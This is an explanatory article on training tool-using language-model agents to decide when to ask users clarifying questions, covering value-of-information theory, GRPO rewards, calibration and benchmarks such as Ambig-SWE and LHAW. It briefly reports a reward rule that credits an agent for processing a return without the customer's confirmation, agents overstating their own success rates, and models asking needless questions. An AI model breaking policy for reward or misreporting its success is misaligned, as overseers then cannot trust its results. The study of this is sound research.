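# Reinforcement learning of tool-using agents that can ask the user

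## Asking the user as one action among others

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step, the model reads the record of the task so far and writes one action, which can be a tool call (such as opening a file, running a command or looking up an order), a message to the user, or a final answer. Surrounding software executes any tool call and adds the result to the record as text. Coding assistants, customer-service systems and research assistants all work this way. Users often leave something out of their instructions that the task depends on. The agent can then search for the missing detail, guess it, or ask the user.

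Reinforcement learning can train an agent to make that choice. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Researchers give the agent an *ask action*, which sends the user a question and returns the reply. Training takes far more conversations than people would sit through, so a *simulated user* usually answers. This is most often a second language model given a description of what the user wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces this use of simulation to early work on dialogue systems. Most experiments with tool-using agents date from 2025 and 2026 and rely on simulated users, so their results mainly describe how one model deals with another.

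### One bug report, step by step

Suppose a user tells a coding agent that exporting a report crashes the program and asks for a fix, but doesn't include the error message. This is an *underspecified task*, meaning that the instructions omit something the agent needs to complete it correctly, or are vague or contradictory about it. The agent first investigates on its own by listing the project's files, opening the export module, and writing a short script that exports a sample report. The script runs without an error, and so does a second script with a larger report, so the agent hasn't reproduced the crash.

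The agent now calls its ask tool to ask the user what error message appears. The reply, a Unicode error about a character outside the ASCII set, comes back the same way as any other tool's output. The agent uses this error to reproduce the crash with a sample report that contains an accented name. It changes the line that opens the output file so that the program writes UTF-8, runs the script again, runs the project's tests, and gives a final answer that describes the patch.

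One complete attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the final result, is a *rollout* (many papers call it a trajectory). Language models sample their output, so a second rollout of the same task may go differently. The agent might decide that the crash comes from a missing folder, patch that, and stop without ever asking the user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows a rollout much like the invented one above, on a task from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real GitHub issues with tests. The agent failed several times to reproduce a bug from a vague report, then asked the simulated user a question and fixed the bug.

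### The decision problem

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, give a compact formal version. A hidden context $c$ stands for the user's characteristics and preferences. It stays fixed for the whole rollout, and the agent never sees it. At turn $t$ the agent has a history $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t)$ of what it has observed and done. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which is the language model with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next action. The action set has two parts:

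$$\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_u \cup \mathcal{A}_e$$

Actions in $\mathcal{A}_u$ need a response from the user, and actions in $\mathcal{A}_e$ involve only tools and other systems. The rollout ends after at most $T$ turns. In the bug example, the error message belongs to $c$, opening a file belongs to $\mathcal{A}_e$, and the question belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. Yao, Cen and their co-authors also count an answer as part of $\mathcal{A}_u$ if the user has to verify it, which is a less obvious case.

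In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent sees the current state, which holds everything relevant to its next choice. A tool-using agent that can ask the user sees only part of that state, so its problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. For example, two people could send the same bug report about the same project, one with an encoding fault and the other with a missing folder. Before the agent asks a question, its record would be identical in both cases, yet the right patch differs. No policy can reliably give both people the right patch without a further observation, and reading more files will not supply it if the distinguishing fact exists only in the user's head or on the user's machine. Asking leaves the code unchanged, so any value it has comes from the later actions that the reply changes. A question is worth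 asking when that expected gain outweighs the burden on the user. The policy has to depend on the history because a reply from turn 4 may determine what the agent should do at turn 20.

Yao, Cen and their co-authors call their version a contextual Markov decision process. It differs from a POMDP mostly in notation, since treating $c$ as a hidden part of the state turns it into one.

Customer service is a second example of this structure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that handles shop orders or flight bookings for a simulated customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes this task as a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the company's database and the customer's identity, wishes and progress through the conversation. A tool call reads or changes the database deterministically, but the customer's reply to a message is random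 because a language model samples it. The customer may also reveal the full request gradually.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also gave the simulated user tools. In its telephone-support tasks, only the customer can switch off airplane mode on their phone, so the agent has to ask for actions as well as facts. The formal model therefore has two players, each with its own view of a shared world, and only one of them acts per turn. Success on a single attempt was around 20% lower when the agent had to work through the user than when it controlled every tool itself. The models tested were from early 2025, and the size of the drop may well have changed since. The comparison still separates an agent's ability to work out a repair from its ability to get the user to carry it out.

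### What an ask tool looks like

The simplest ask tool has a name, one text argument and a text result. For example, the agent calls `ask_user(question="What error message do you see?")`, and the user's reply becomes that call's observation. Sun and colleagues use this form because it lets them treat conversation with the user as ordinary tool calling. A rollout is then a sequence of actions and observations, $(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$, whether an observation comes from a file, a search engine or a person.

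*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of deliberately incomplete long tasks, provides its `ask_user` tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, so the same tool works across several existing benchmarks. A language model plays the user. It is given the complete original task and a list of the details that the researchers removed, and it is instructed to answer only questions about those details and otherwise tell the agent to use its best judgment. The simulator in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) follows a similar rule. It answers in one sentence, strictly from the user's hidden intent, and dismisses as irrelevant any question that the intent does not settle. Both simulators have a complete description of what the user wants, and neither becomes less willing to answer as questions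 accumulate. This makes rewards easy to compute but leaves out much of what makes real users difficult.

τ-bench has no ask tool. Any ordinary message from the agent goes to the customer, who opens the conversation, answers each message and decides when it is over. One message may ask for an order number, and the next may refuse a refund or report a completed booking. All of them count toward the same limit of 30 actions, along with the tool calls. To count the questions, a researcher would have to read the messages and classify them, whereas an ask tool leaves a separate entry in the log each time. The two designs also set different defaults. A customer-service agent in τ-bench is in conversation from the start and has to work out what to say. A coding agent with an ask tool works in silence unless it chooses to interrupt.

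An agent that has a tool for asking the user may not use it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three models through 100 sessions each of underspecified office tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues tested the same three models on incomplete tasks from the same simulated firm and found rates of 87%, 79% and 32%, respectively. The models rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates differ widely, so an ask rate probably reflects the tasks and the set-up as well as the model. Newer models have since replaced all three.

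### Learning from the final result

The simplest training signal is an *outcome reward*, which a program computes from the final result alone. For a bug fix, the reward can be 1 if the project's tests pass and 0 if they fail. τ-bench gives 1 when the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. An outcome reward reflects the agent's steps only when they change the result. For example, Yao and colleagues note that their rule can give 1 to an agent that breaks the shop's policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

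To learn from such rewards, Sun and colleagues and many others use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from work on mathematical reasoning. The current model produces a group of $G$ rollouts of the same task, which earn rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$. Each rollout then receives an *advantage*, a number that places its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

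Take four rollouts of the export bug, two of which succeed.

| What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the error message, then fixed the encoding | 1 | +1 |
| Guessed an encoding fault and was right | 1 | +1 |
| Guessed a missing folder and was wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Asked which operating system the user has, then patched the wrong line | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ for the standard deviation gives advantages of about plus or minus 0.87 instead.) The update raises the probability of the text the model wrote in the two successful rollouts and lowers it in the two failed ones.

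In the basic method, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the useful question about the error message gets the same credit as the file listing before it. In this group, one successful rollout and one failed rollout include a question, so their effects on the agent's general tendency to ask roughly cancel. That tendency increases only if, over many tasks, rollouts with questions succeed more often than other rollouts of the same task.

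A group in which every rollout fails provides no training signal. If all four agents guess wrongly and none asks, each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero for all of them, even though a single question would have solved the task. Outcome-based training therefore cannot reinforce asking in a model that never asks. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in 100 sessions, so it would have been a poor starting point for training on those tasks.

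In their version, Sun and colleagues sample eight rollouts per group and clip each reward to the range from 0 to 1 before subtracting the mean. A second clipping rule limits how strongly one update can reinforce a change in any token's probability. They also exclude from the update all text that the model did not write, including tool outputs and the user's replies, so the agent is not trained to predict what the user will say.

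### Why complete instructions teach an agent not to ask

Most agent benchmarks do not reward questions, because their designers tried to make questions unnecessary. Sun and colleagues observe that dataset designers deliberately write prompts that contain everything the solution requires. Yao, Shinn and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2024 about tests that give the agent all the information at the start and then leave it to work alone. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) formalizes the difference by including in each task a set $\mathcal{K}$ of information that only the user holds. In an ordinary autonomous task, $\mathcal{K} = \emptyset$.

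When $\mathcal{K}$ is empty, no reply can give the agent information it needs but doesn't have. If there is also no user, nobody answers the question. Either way, asking uses up a turn, and in a GRPO group the rollouts with questions have no systematic advantage over those without. Training on such tasks can make an agent very good at finishing tasks alone, but it gives the agent no practice in recognizing tasks it can't finish alone.

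Researchers give the agent a reason to ask by altering a complete task. Sun and colleagues have a language model rewrite the precise prompt as a vague one with the same intent, while the simulated user keeps the precise version. *AppWorld-UL* also changes the environment. If the task is to return a red shirt from a past order, the designers can make the request ambiguous by adding shirts in several colours to the order history. They can also remove the red shirt, so that the agent has to report the problem and ask for another goal.

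Pu and colleagues delete pieces of the instruction and then run agents on the result to see whether the deletion matters. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 three tries at each of 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. With the full instructions, it solved every task at least once, partly because Pu and colleagues had kept only tasks that this model and two others could solve. With pieces missing, it solved 47% of the tasks when it had nobody to ask, and 78% when it had a tool for asking a simulated user who knew every missing piece. The ask tool therefore recovered more than half of the loss.

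### Question tools in products

Commercial coding agents now include question tools of this kind. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, part of the developer documentation for Claude Code, describes two situations in which Claude requests input from the user. The first is a *permission request*, in which the agent asks the user to authorize a tool use it has already chosen, such as deleting files. In the second, Claude asks a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project, through a tool named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic, Claude usually decides when to use its tools, so the choice between asking and guessing is largely left to the model. Spring (2026), the project behind a widely used Java framework, has published its own version of AskUserQuestion, which asks the user multiple-choice questions and works with models from several companies.

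OpenAI defines two terms for permission in Codex, its coding agent. An approval policy is the set of rules for when Codex must ask before taking an action, and an approval request is Codex asking to allow a restricted action. Rao's code change *Feat: request user input tool*, preserved in a public copy of the Codex source code, adds a tool for asking the user questions in the middle of a turn. Its schema allows one to three questions per call and recommends asking only one unless several independent decisions block progress.

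*Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026), a personal blog post, describes a later variant in which the agent can ask a question and keep working. This differs from the formal description above, where the reply to a question is always the next observation. The agent must choose what to do while it waits, and some of that work may rest on a guess that the reply shows to be wrong.

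## When a question is worth its cost

In decision theory, the *value of a question* is the agent's expected success after the reply minus its expected success without it. The agent should ask when this value exceeds the *interruption cost*, which is the time or effort the question takes from the user, or the annoyance it causes.

Ronald Howard worked out the theory of what information is worth to a decision maker in *Information Value Theory* (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). Claude Shannon's earlier measure of information depends only on probabilities, but a decision maker also needs to know what is at stake. Howard pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information by Shannon's measure.

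Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who reveals one of the unknown numbers before the company bids. Knowing its own cost would add 1/96 to the expected profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it helps the company far more because it determines whether the company can win the contract. No real inquiry about either number could be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer.

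The same limit applies to an agent. If it already has a 95% chance of success, no question can raise that chance by more than 5 percentage points. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), which models the choice between acting and asking in conversation, calls this limit *expected regret*.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent's best guess about a missing detail is right with probability 0.5, and the task succeeds only if the guess is right. The user can answer a question about it with probability 0.8, and an answer raises the chance of success to 0.9. If the user can't answer, the agent falls back on its guess. Expected success after asking is

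$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

The question is therefore worth 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, which is also 0.8 × 0.4. The agent should ask if the cost of interrupting the user is less than that. Cost and success must be in the same unit, so a cost of 0.1 means the user would accept a chance of success 10 percentage points lower to avoid the interruption. With that cost, asking leaves a net gain of 0.22.

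Now suppose a file in the project settles the matter, and the penalty for the time and computing needed to find it is 0.02. Searching gives 0.9 − 0.02 = 0.88, while asking gives 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72. Searching is therefore better, and once the agent has found the file, asking adds nothing. "Expected success without the reply" therefore has to mean the best the agent can do by any other route, which may be much better than its current guess. Searching first can be better even when the search is unreliable. If the file contains the detail only 60% of the time, searching first and asking if necessary gives about 0.81, against 0.76 for asking first and searching if necessary.

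Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general form of this rule to language models. The agent holds a belief $b$, a probability for each possible user intent $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ is the utility of action $a$ if the intent is $\theta$. The value of acting now is that of the best available action:

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

For a question $q$, each possible reply $y$ would change the belief to $b_y$. The net value of asking is

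$$\sum_y p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b) - c$$

where $c$ is the cost of one question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts when no question has a positive one.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to an email assistant called LookOut. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. Each option had one utility if the user wanted to schedule something and another if the user didn't, and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility.

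Suppose the right choice is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and asking 0.8 in either case. Acting has an expected utility of $p$, doing nothing has $1 - p$, and asking has 0.8. LookOut should do nothing when $p$ is below 0.2, act when it is above 0.8, and ask in between. A designer can skip the calculation and set the two thresholds directly, but Horvitz notes that this still assumes some set of utilities. In this example, a designer who tells the assistant to ask unless it is at least 90% sure is assuming that asking has a utility of 0.9, which is 0.1 less than the right choice.

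How much a question burdens the user also depends on when the agent asks it. Horvitz measured how long people spent on a message before they turned to their calendar, and LookOut used the results to delay its offers of help, waiting longer for longer messages.

A fixed confidence threshold fits only one combination of stakes and costs. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned 10. With a question cost of 0.01, their method reached a utility of 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold they could find. Across all their tasks, including flight booking and online shopping, it equalled or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They describe the method as parameter-free, although someone still has to specify the cost of a question and the utility of each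 outcome.

### Hard cases

An agent can be completely uncertain about something and still have no reason to ask. Suppose the user hasn't said whether a report is for a manager or a client, but both would get the same report. Asking has no value because neither reply would change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* proves this more generally. If the agent picks the best action after each reply, from the same set of actions it had before, asking cannot worsen its expected result before any penalty for asking is subtracted. Asking improves that result only if some reply would change the agent's choice. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but allows that a question may have some value as politeness, which a measure of task success leaves out.

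Users don't always know the answer. If the user in the worked example could answer only 20% of the time, the question would be worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, less than its cost of 0.1. A user who guesses can do more harm than one who admits not knowing. Suppose the user still knows the answer 80% of the time but otherwise makes one up, and the agent believes the made-up answers and succeeds in only 10% of those cases. The value of the question falls from 0.32 to 0.24. Simulated users such as the one Pu and colleagues built don't invent answers, so an agent trained with them gets no practice at doubting a reply.

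Two questions may be useful only together. To deploy a program, for example, an agent may need both a server address and an account name. Suppose its chance of success is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise, and each question carries a penalty of 0.1. An agent that evaluates one question at a time would find each worthless and never ask, although asking both would bring a net gain of 0.6. Dong and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, so it can make this error. In Howard's bidding example, knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, 28/96. The agent in *NeuronSifter* (2026), which chooses biomedical measurements, handles such cases by looking several steps ahead. An agent talking to a user can also ask both questions in one message.

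An agent can sometimes ask a better question if it investigates first. In the export bug from the previous section, the agent could have begun by asking for more details. Say that such a vague question gets a useful answer 30% of the time, which makes it worth 0.12, or 0.02 after subtracting 0.1 for the interruption. If investigating first leads to a precise question worth 0.32, subtracting 0.1 for the interruption and 0.02 for the investigation leaves 0.20. An agent that compares only asking now with guessing now would send the vague question. It also has to consider investigating before it asks, especially since it will discover some gaps only while working.

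Finally, a question is worth less when the user can easily spot and reverse a wrong guess. The worked example counted failure as 0. If such a failure is instead worth 0.7, turning it into a success gains only 0.3. The question's value falls to 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.096, just below its cost of 0.1, so the agent should guess. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact day and time of a meeting, it limited the damage in a related way, by opening the calendar at the most likely week and leaving the rest to the user. A pass-or-fail reward doesn't reflect how easily a mistake can be undone, because it gives 0 both for a badly named file and for a deleted database.

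### What the model has to know about itself

The rule depends on estimates of success, which are useful only if they are *calibrated*. For example, a calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, after finishing its tasks, estimated its success rate at 77% when the true rate was 22%. By that estimate, a question could add at most 0.23 to the success rate, while the real room for improvement was 0.78. Telling the model to look for bugs in its work generally gave the best calibration, but did not remove the overconfidence.

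Working on a task doesn't necessarily correct a model's estimate of whether it will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for their confidence at each step of real software repairs. Most OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure as they worked, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident. Newer models may behave differently.

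To decide whether to ask a question, an agent has to estimate how much the reply would change its chance of success. Knowing its current chance, even exactly, is not enough. That chance may be 30% because the user left out a detail or because the algorithm is too hard for the agent, and a question helps only in the first case.

### Deferring to a stronger model

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives an exact threshold for a related decision, in which a weak model can hand its task to a stronger model partway through. It does not involve a user. The weak model works for up to $T$ steps, each costing $\kappa$. Handing over costs $\gamma$, a wrong final answer costs $L$, and the stronger model is right with probability $q$. At step $t$, the weak model has an estimate $B_t$ of its own chance of success. Finishing alone has an expected cost of $(T-t)\kappa + (1-B_t)L$, and handing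 over costs $\gamma + (1-q)L$. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}$$

With $L = 1$ and no cost per step, this is again the break-even rule, under which the agent hands over when the gain in expected success exceeds the cost. The formula ignores a third option, working one more step and then deciding. Shaikh calls the policy that includes this option optimal stopping, and compared it with the formula on 40,000 simulated queries.

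| Policy | Correct | Cost per query | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0% |
| Strong model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 100% |
| Threshold formula | 93.4% | 0.129 | 68% |
| Optimal stopping | 96.0% | 0.111 | 40% |

The formula handed queries over too early. Its threshold at the first step was 0.828, while the weak model's initial chance of success was 0.60, so it handed over 62% of queries immediately. Under optimal stopping, the threshold stayed below 0.1 until the last step, because the penalty for one more step was only 0.002 and that step might provide enough information to decide. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times as large, the best policy was to hand over immediately. The simulation also assumes that the strong model does equally well on every query, which is why two policies appear to beat it. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from that result.

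Calibration mattered a great deal. Shaikh proves that, when the model uses the threshold formula, errors in its estimate add at most $L$ times their average size to the expected cost. In another simulation, he gave 30% of the failing queries the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries the model handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, because these failures now looked like successes.

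He also ran a small test on 257 programming tasks with two real models, using a simpler fixed threshold. The weak model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and 74.7% when it could hand tasks to the stronger model. The stronger model could solve only 54 of the 97 tasks that the weak model failed alone. These results apply only partly to asking users, because a stronger model brings skill and takes over the task, while a user usually supplies a fact and leaves the work to the agent.

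### Why training replaces the calculation

Carrying out the calculation before every step is slow and often impractical. With five candidate questions and four possible replies to each, the model in Dong and colleagues' method has to re-estimate its beliefs 20 times before it asks anything. They also restrict the model to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that it can list the possible replies, which it couldn't do for an open-ended question such as "What error message do you see?"

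Reinforcement learning can reach the same decision through averages. Let the reward be 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus $c$ for each question. In the worked example, rollouts that ask earn 0.82 − $c$ on average, and rollouts that guess earn 0.5. Training therefore favours asking when $c$ is below 0.32, even though nobody has calculated that threshold. The policy has to learn to recognize from the record of the task when a question is worth the penalty. Sun and colleagues use a more detailed reward that penalizes the user's effort.

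Shaikh argues against training the whole decision in this way. If the estimate of success is separate, a change in the penalty for asking requires only new thresholds instead of a retrained policy, and people can inspect the estimate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains the estimate itself. The agent states its confidence at each step, and the reward compares this with the final result using a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the agent its best expected score when it reports the probability it actually believes. On simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

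Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, instead reward questions for the information they yield. They add a second model to τ-bench that reads each tool result and may ask the simulated customer a question. Its reward is how much the reply raises the log-probability it assigns to a written statement of the customer's true goal, divided by the statement's length. Not asking earns 0. With a small model as the questioner, average success rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8%, and training cut the number of times it stepped in from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. But this method has the weakness that Howard saw in Shannon's measure, because it rewards any detail that makes the goal more predictable, whether or not the detail changes what the agent should do.

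Whichever reward researchers choose, the agent learns to estimate a question's value from the users it trains with. If the simulated user answers 80% of the time and real users only 40%, a question that was worth 0.32 in training is worth 0.16 in use. With a penalty of 0.2 per question, the trained agent would keep asking when it should guess.

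## Coding tasks with missing details and a simulated issue author

Bug reports from open-source software are convenient for testing whether agents ask for missing details. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 such reports from 12 Python projects, each with the project's code from before the fix and tests that check the fix. Human reviewers screened out reports that were too vague to act on, so researchers can take a report with enough detail, remove some of it, and see whether an agent recovers it by asking.

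*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with all 500 reports. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a short summary meant to convey the general problem without enough detail to solve it. GPT-4o also played the report's author. This simulated author had the complete report, the developers' discussion of it, and the paths of the files that needed changing. When it had no answer to a question, it replied that it didn't have that information. The agent saw only the summary and the code, and its patch was scored with the original tests.

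### One report with its key detail removed

One of the reports concerns Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, whose `Header.fromstring` method fails in Python 3 when its input is bytes instead of text. The summary mentions only "a method" that fails on byte input, unlike a counterpart that handles both text and binary modes. An agent that has only the summary can search the library for candidates, but it may fix the wrong method.

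Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method had the problem and requested a byte string that failed. The simulated author named `Header.fromstring`. It had no specific example but said the input should contain the full header data as bytes. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nearly the same two questions.

The agent can now open the right method, pass it some bytes to reproduce the failure, and change the code to accept both types. The run counts as a success if the patch passes the tests for the original fix and doesn't break anything that worked before. The first answer narrowed the search from a whole library to one method, but the second added little, because the agent could have made up a byte string itself.

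### Detecting the gap, asking about it and using the answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested these three abilities separately. To measure how well agents use answers, they compared three conditions. In the Full condition, the agent had the complete report and the developers' discussion, but no user to question. In the Hidden condition, it had only the summary. In the Interaction condition, it had the summary and could question the simulated author up to three times. The prompt for the Interaction condition told the agent that the user was holding back useful details and instructed it to ask, because most models otherwise never did. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether agents would ask without being told to.

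All six models solved significantly more issues in the Interaction condition than in the Hidden one, by as much as 74% in relative terms, but significantly fewer than in the Full condition. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its own Full score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 about 80%, Deepseek-v2 59%, and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. With the user's help, Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the two newest models, Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. Its text says both solved between 41% and 46%, but its breakdown by type of question implies about 62% and 55%. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

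To test whether agents could detect missing details, Vijayvargiya and colleagues randomly gave them either the complete report or the summary and made asking optional. An agent was right if it asked questions when given a summary or started work without asking when given a complete report. They tried three prompts, ranging from a neutral reminder to ask if anything was unclear to a strong warning that success depended on having every detail.

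| Model | Accuracy, neutral prompt | Accuracy, moderate prompt | Accuracy, strong prompt | Asked needlessly, strong prompt | Failed to ask, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% | 57% | 51% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% | 93% | 6% |
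| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

An agent that always asks or never asks scores 50%. Llama almost always asked under the strong prompt, and Qwen never asked under any prompt. Stronger encouragement to ask made Deepseek ask less.

This test should have been easy, because an agent could score well just by noticing that the short, abstract summaries lacked the code and error messages of a complete bug report. Vague reports written by people contained more of both than the generated summaries did, so even Sonnet 4's 89% may overstate how well it would spot gaps in real requests. Finding gaps is also hard when there is nobody to ask. *SpecBench* (Hamblin, Jayarajan and colleagues, 2026) had agents look for flaws in software design proposals and compared their findings with objections that expert maintainers had raised. The best agent scored 44.4%.

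The quality of questions is harder to score. Vijayvargiya and colleagues converted what the agent knew before and after the conversation into numerical vectors and used the distance between them to measure how much it had learned. Qwen averaged 6.02 questions per issue and a distance of 0.179, while Sonnet 4 reached almost the same distance, 0.171, with 4.03 questions. The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Llama averaged 2.61 questions and a distance of only 0.101, and its questions were often general, such as whether any workarounds existed.

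Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku obtained the same amount of information by this measure but solved very different numbers of issues. Since both reached a similar share of their own Full score, the difference probably comes more from programming skill than from how they used the answers. The distance also gives every new detail equal weight, whether or not the repair depends on it. *HiL-Bench*, covered in a later section, instead checks questions against a list of known gaps.

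### Removing chosen details

A summary drops many details at once without showing which of them the repair needed. In LHAW, Pu and colleagues instead remove chosen pieces of the original instruction. A language model first splits the instruction into segments and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input, or background context. It then rates each segment 0, 0.5 or 1 for *criticality*, meaning how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and for *guessability*, meaning how easily the agent could recover the value. The segment's priority for removal is

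$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

If an output file must have a particular name that the agent couldn't guess, the name gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. An equally important input file that the agent could find by listing a folder gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

The researchers can remove a segment in three ways. If a task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code, they can delete the colour, replace it with the vague phrase "a specific shade of blue", or use the generic phrase "an appropriate color". In a test on about 230 altered office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% when the details were deleted and 19.2% when they were vague. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads the model to guess confidently, while a missing detail is easier to notice. The published benchmark uses only deletions, so it leaves out vague wording,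 which may be harder.

The ratings are only a language model's predictions, so Pu and colleagues also run an agent on each altered task, normally three times, and classify the task by the results.

| Class | Result of the runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | The agent needs the missing detail |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, but the results vary | The agent sometimes guesses or finds the detail |
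| Benign | Every run succeeds | The agent reliably fills the gap |
| New task | Every run fails in the same way | The shorter instruction describes a different, complete task |

The last class covers changes such as shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users", which leaves nothing to ask about. A language model judges which tasks fall into this class, and the researchers discard them. The final set contains 285 altered tasks, including 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Of the coding tasks, 31 are critical, 34 divergent and 35 benign.

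### What a question gains

Most models hardly used the ask tool on the coding tasks, even though the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs solved it.

| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without the tool | Solved with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
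| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2's whole gain came from the 31 critical tasks, of which it solved none without the tool and 71% with it. Part of that gain may be a selection effect. Without the tool, GPT-5.2 failed every critical task and solved every divergent and benign one, which is what would happen if its own runs had determined the classes. It even did better on the divergent tasks with details missing (100%) than with the full instructions (84%). If the same runs supplied both the classes and the baseline, GPT-5.2 would probably have solved some of the critical tasks on a fresh attempt without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same 31 tasks without the tool, so a detail that is critical for one agent may not be for another.

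Pu and colleagues also divide the gain in solved tasks by the number of questions asked. On 100 altered tasks from MCP-Atlas, the tool-use benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more with the ask tool. Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17 percentage points per question, or about one more solved task for every six questions, and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, or about one for every 14.

This ratio is an average, but the decision whether to ask depends on how much the next question would help. Another experiment by Pu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. They added a note to Sonnet 4.5's prompt describing the user as either a busy executive or a supervisor waiting to help. With the executive, the agent asked 124 questions over 300 runs and its partial-credit score rose by 16.7 points. With no note, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points, and with the supervisor it asked 266 and gained 25.6.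 The last 80 questions added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each, compared with an average of 0.13 for the first 124.

A language model that reviewed the conversations flagged poor question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs in which the agent asked questions, mostly because the agent put several questions in one message. This criticism is debatable, since two questions in one message may interrupt the user less than two separate messages.

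### New software for a client

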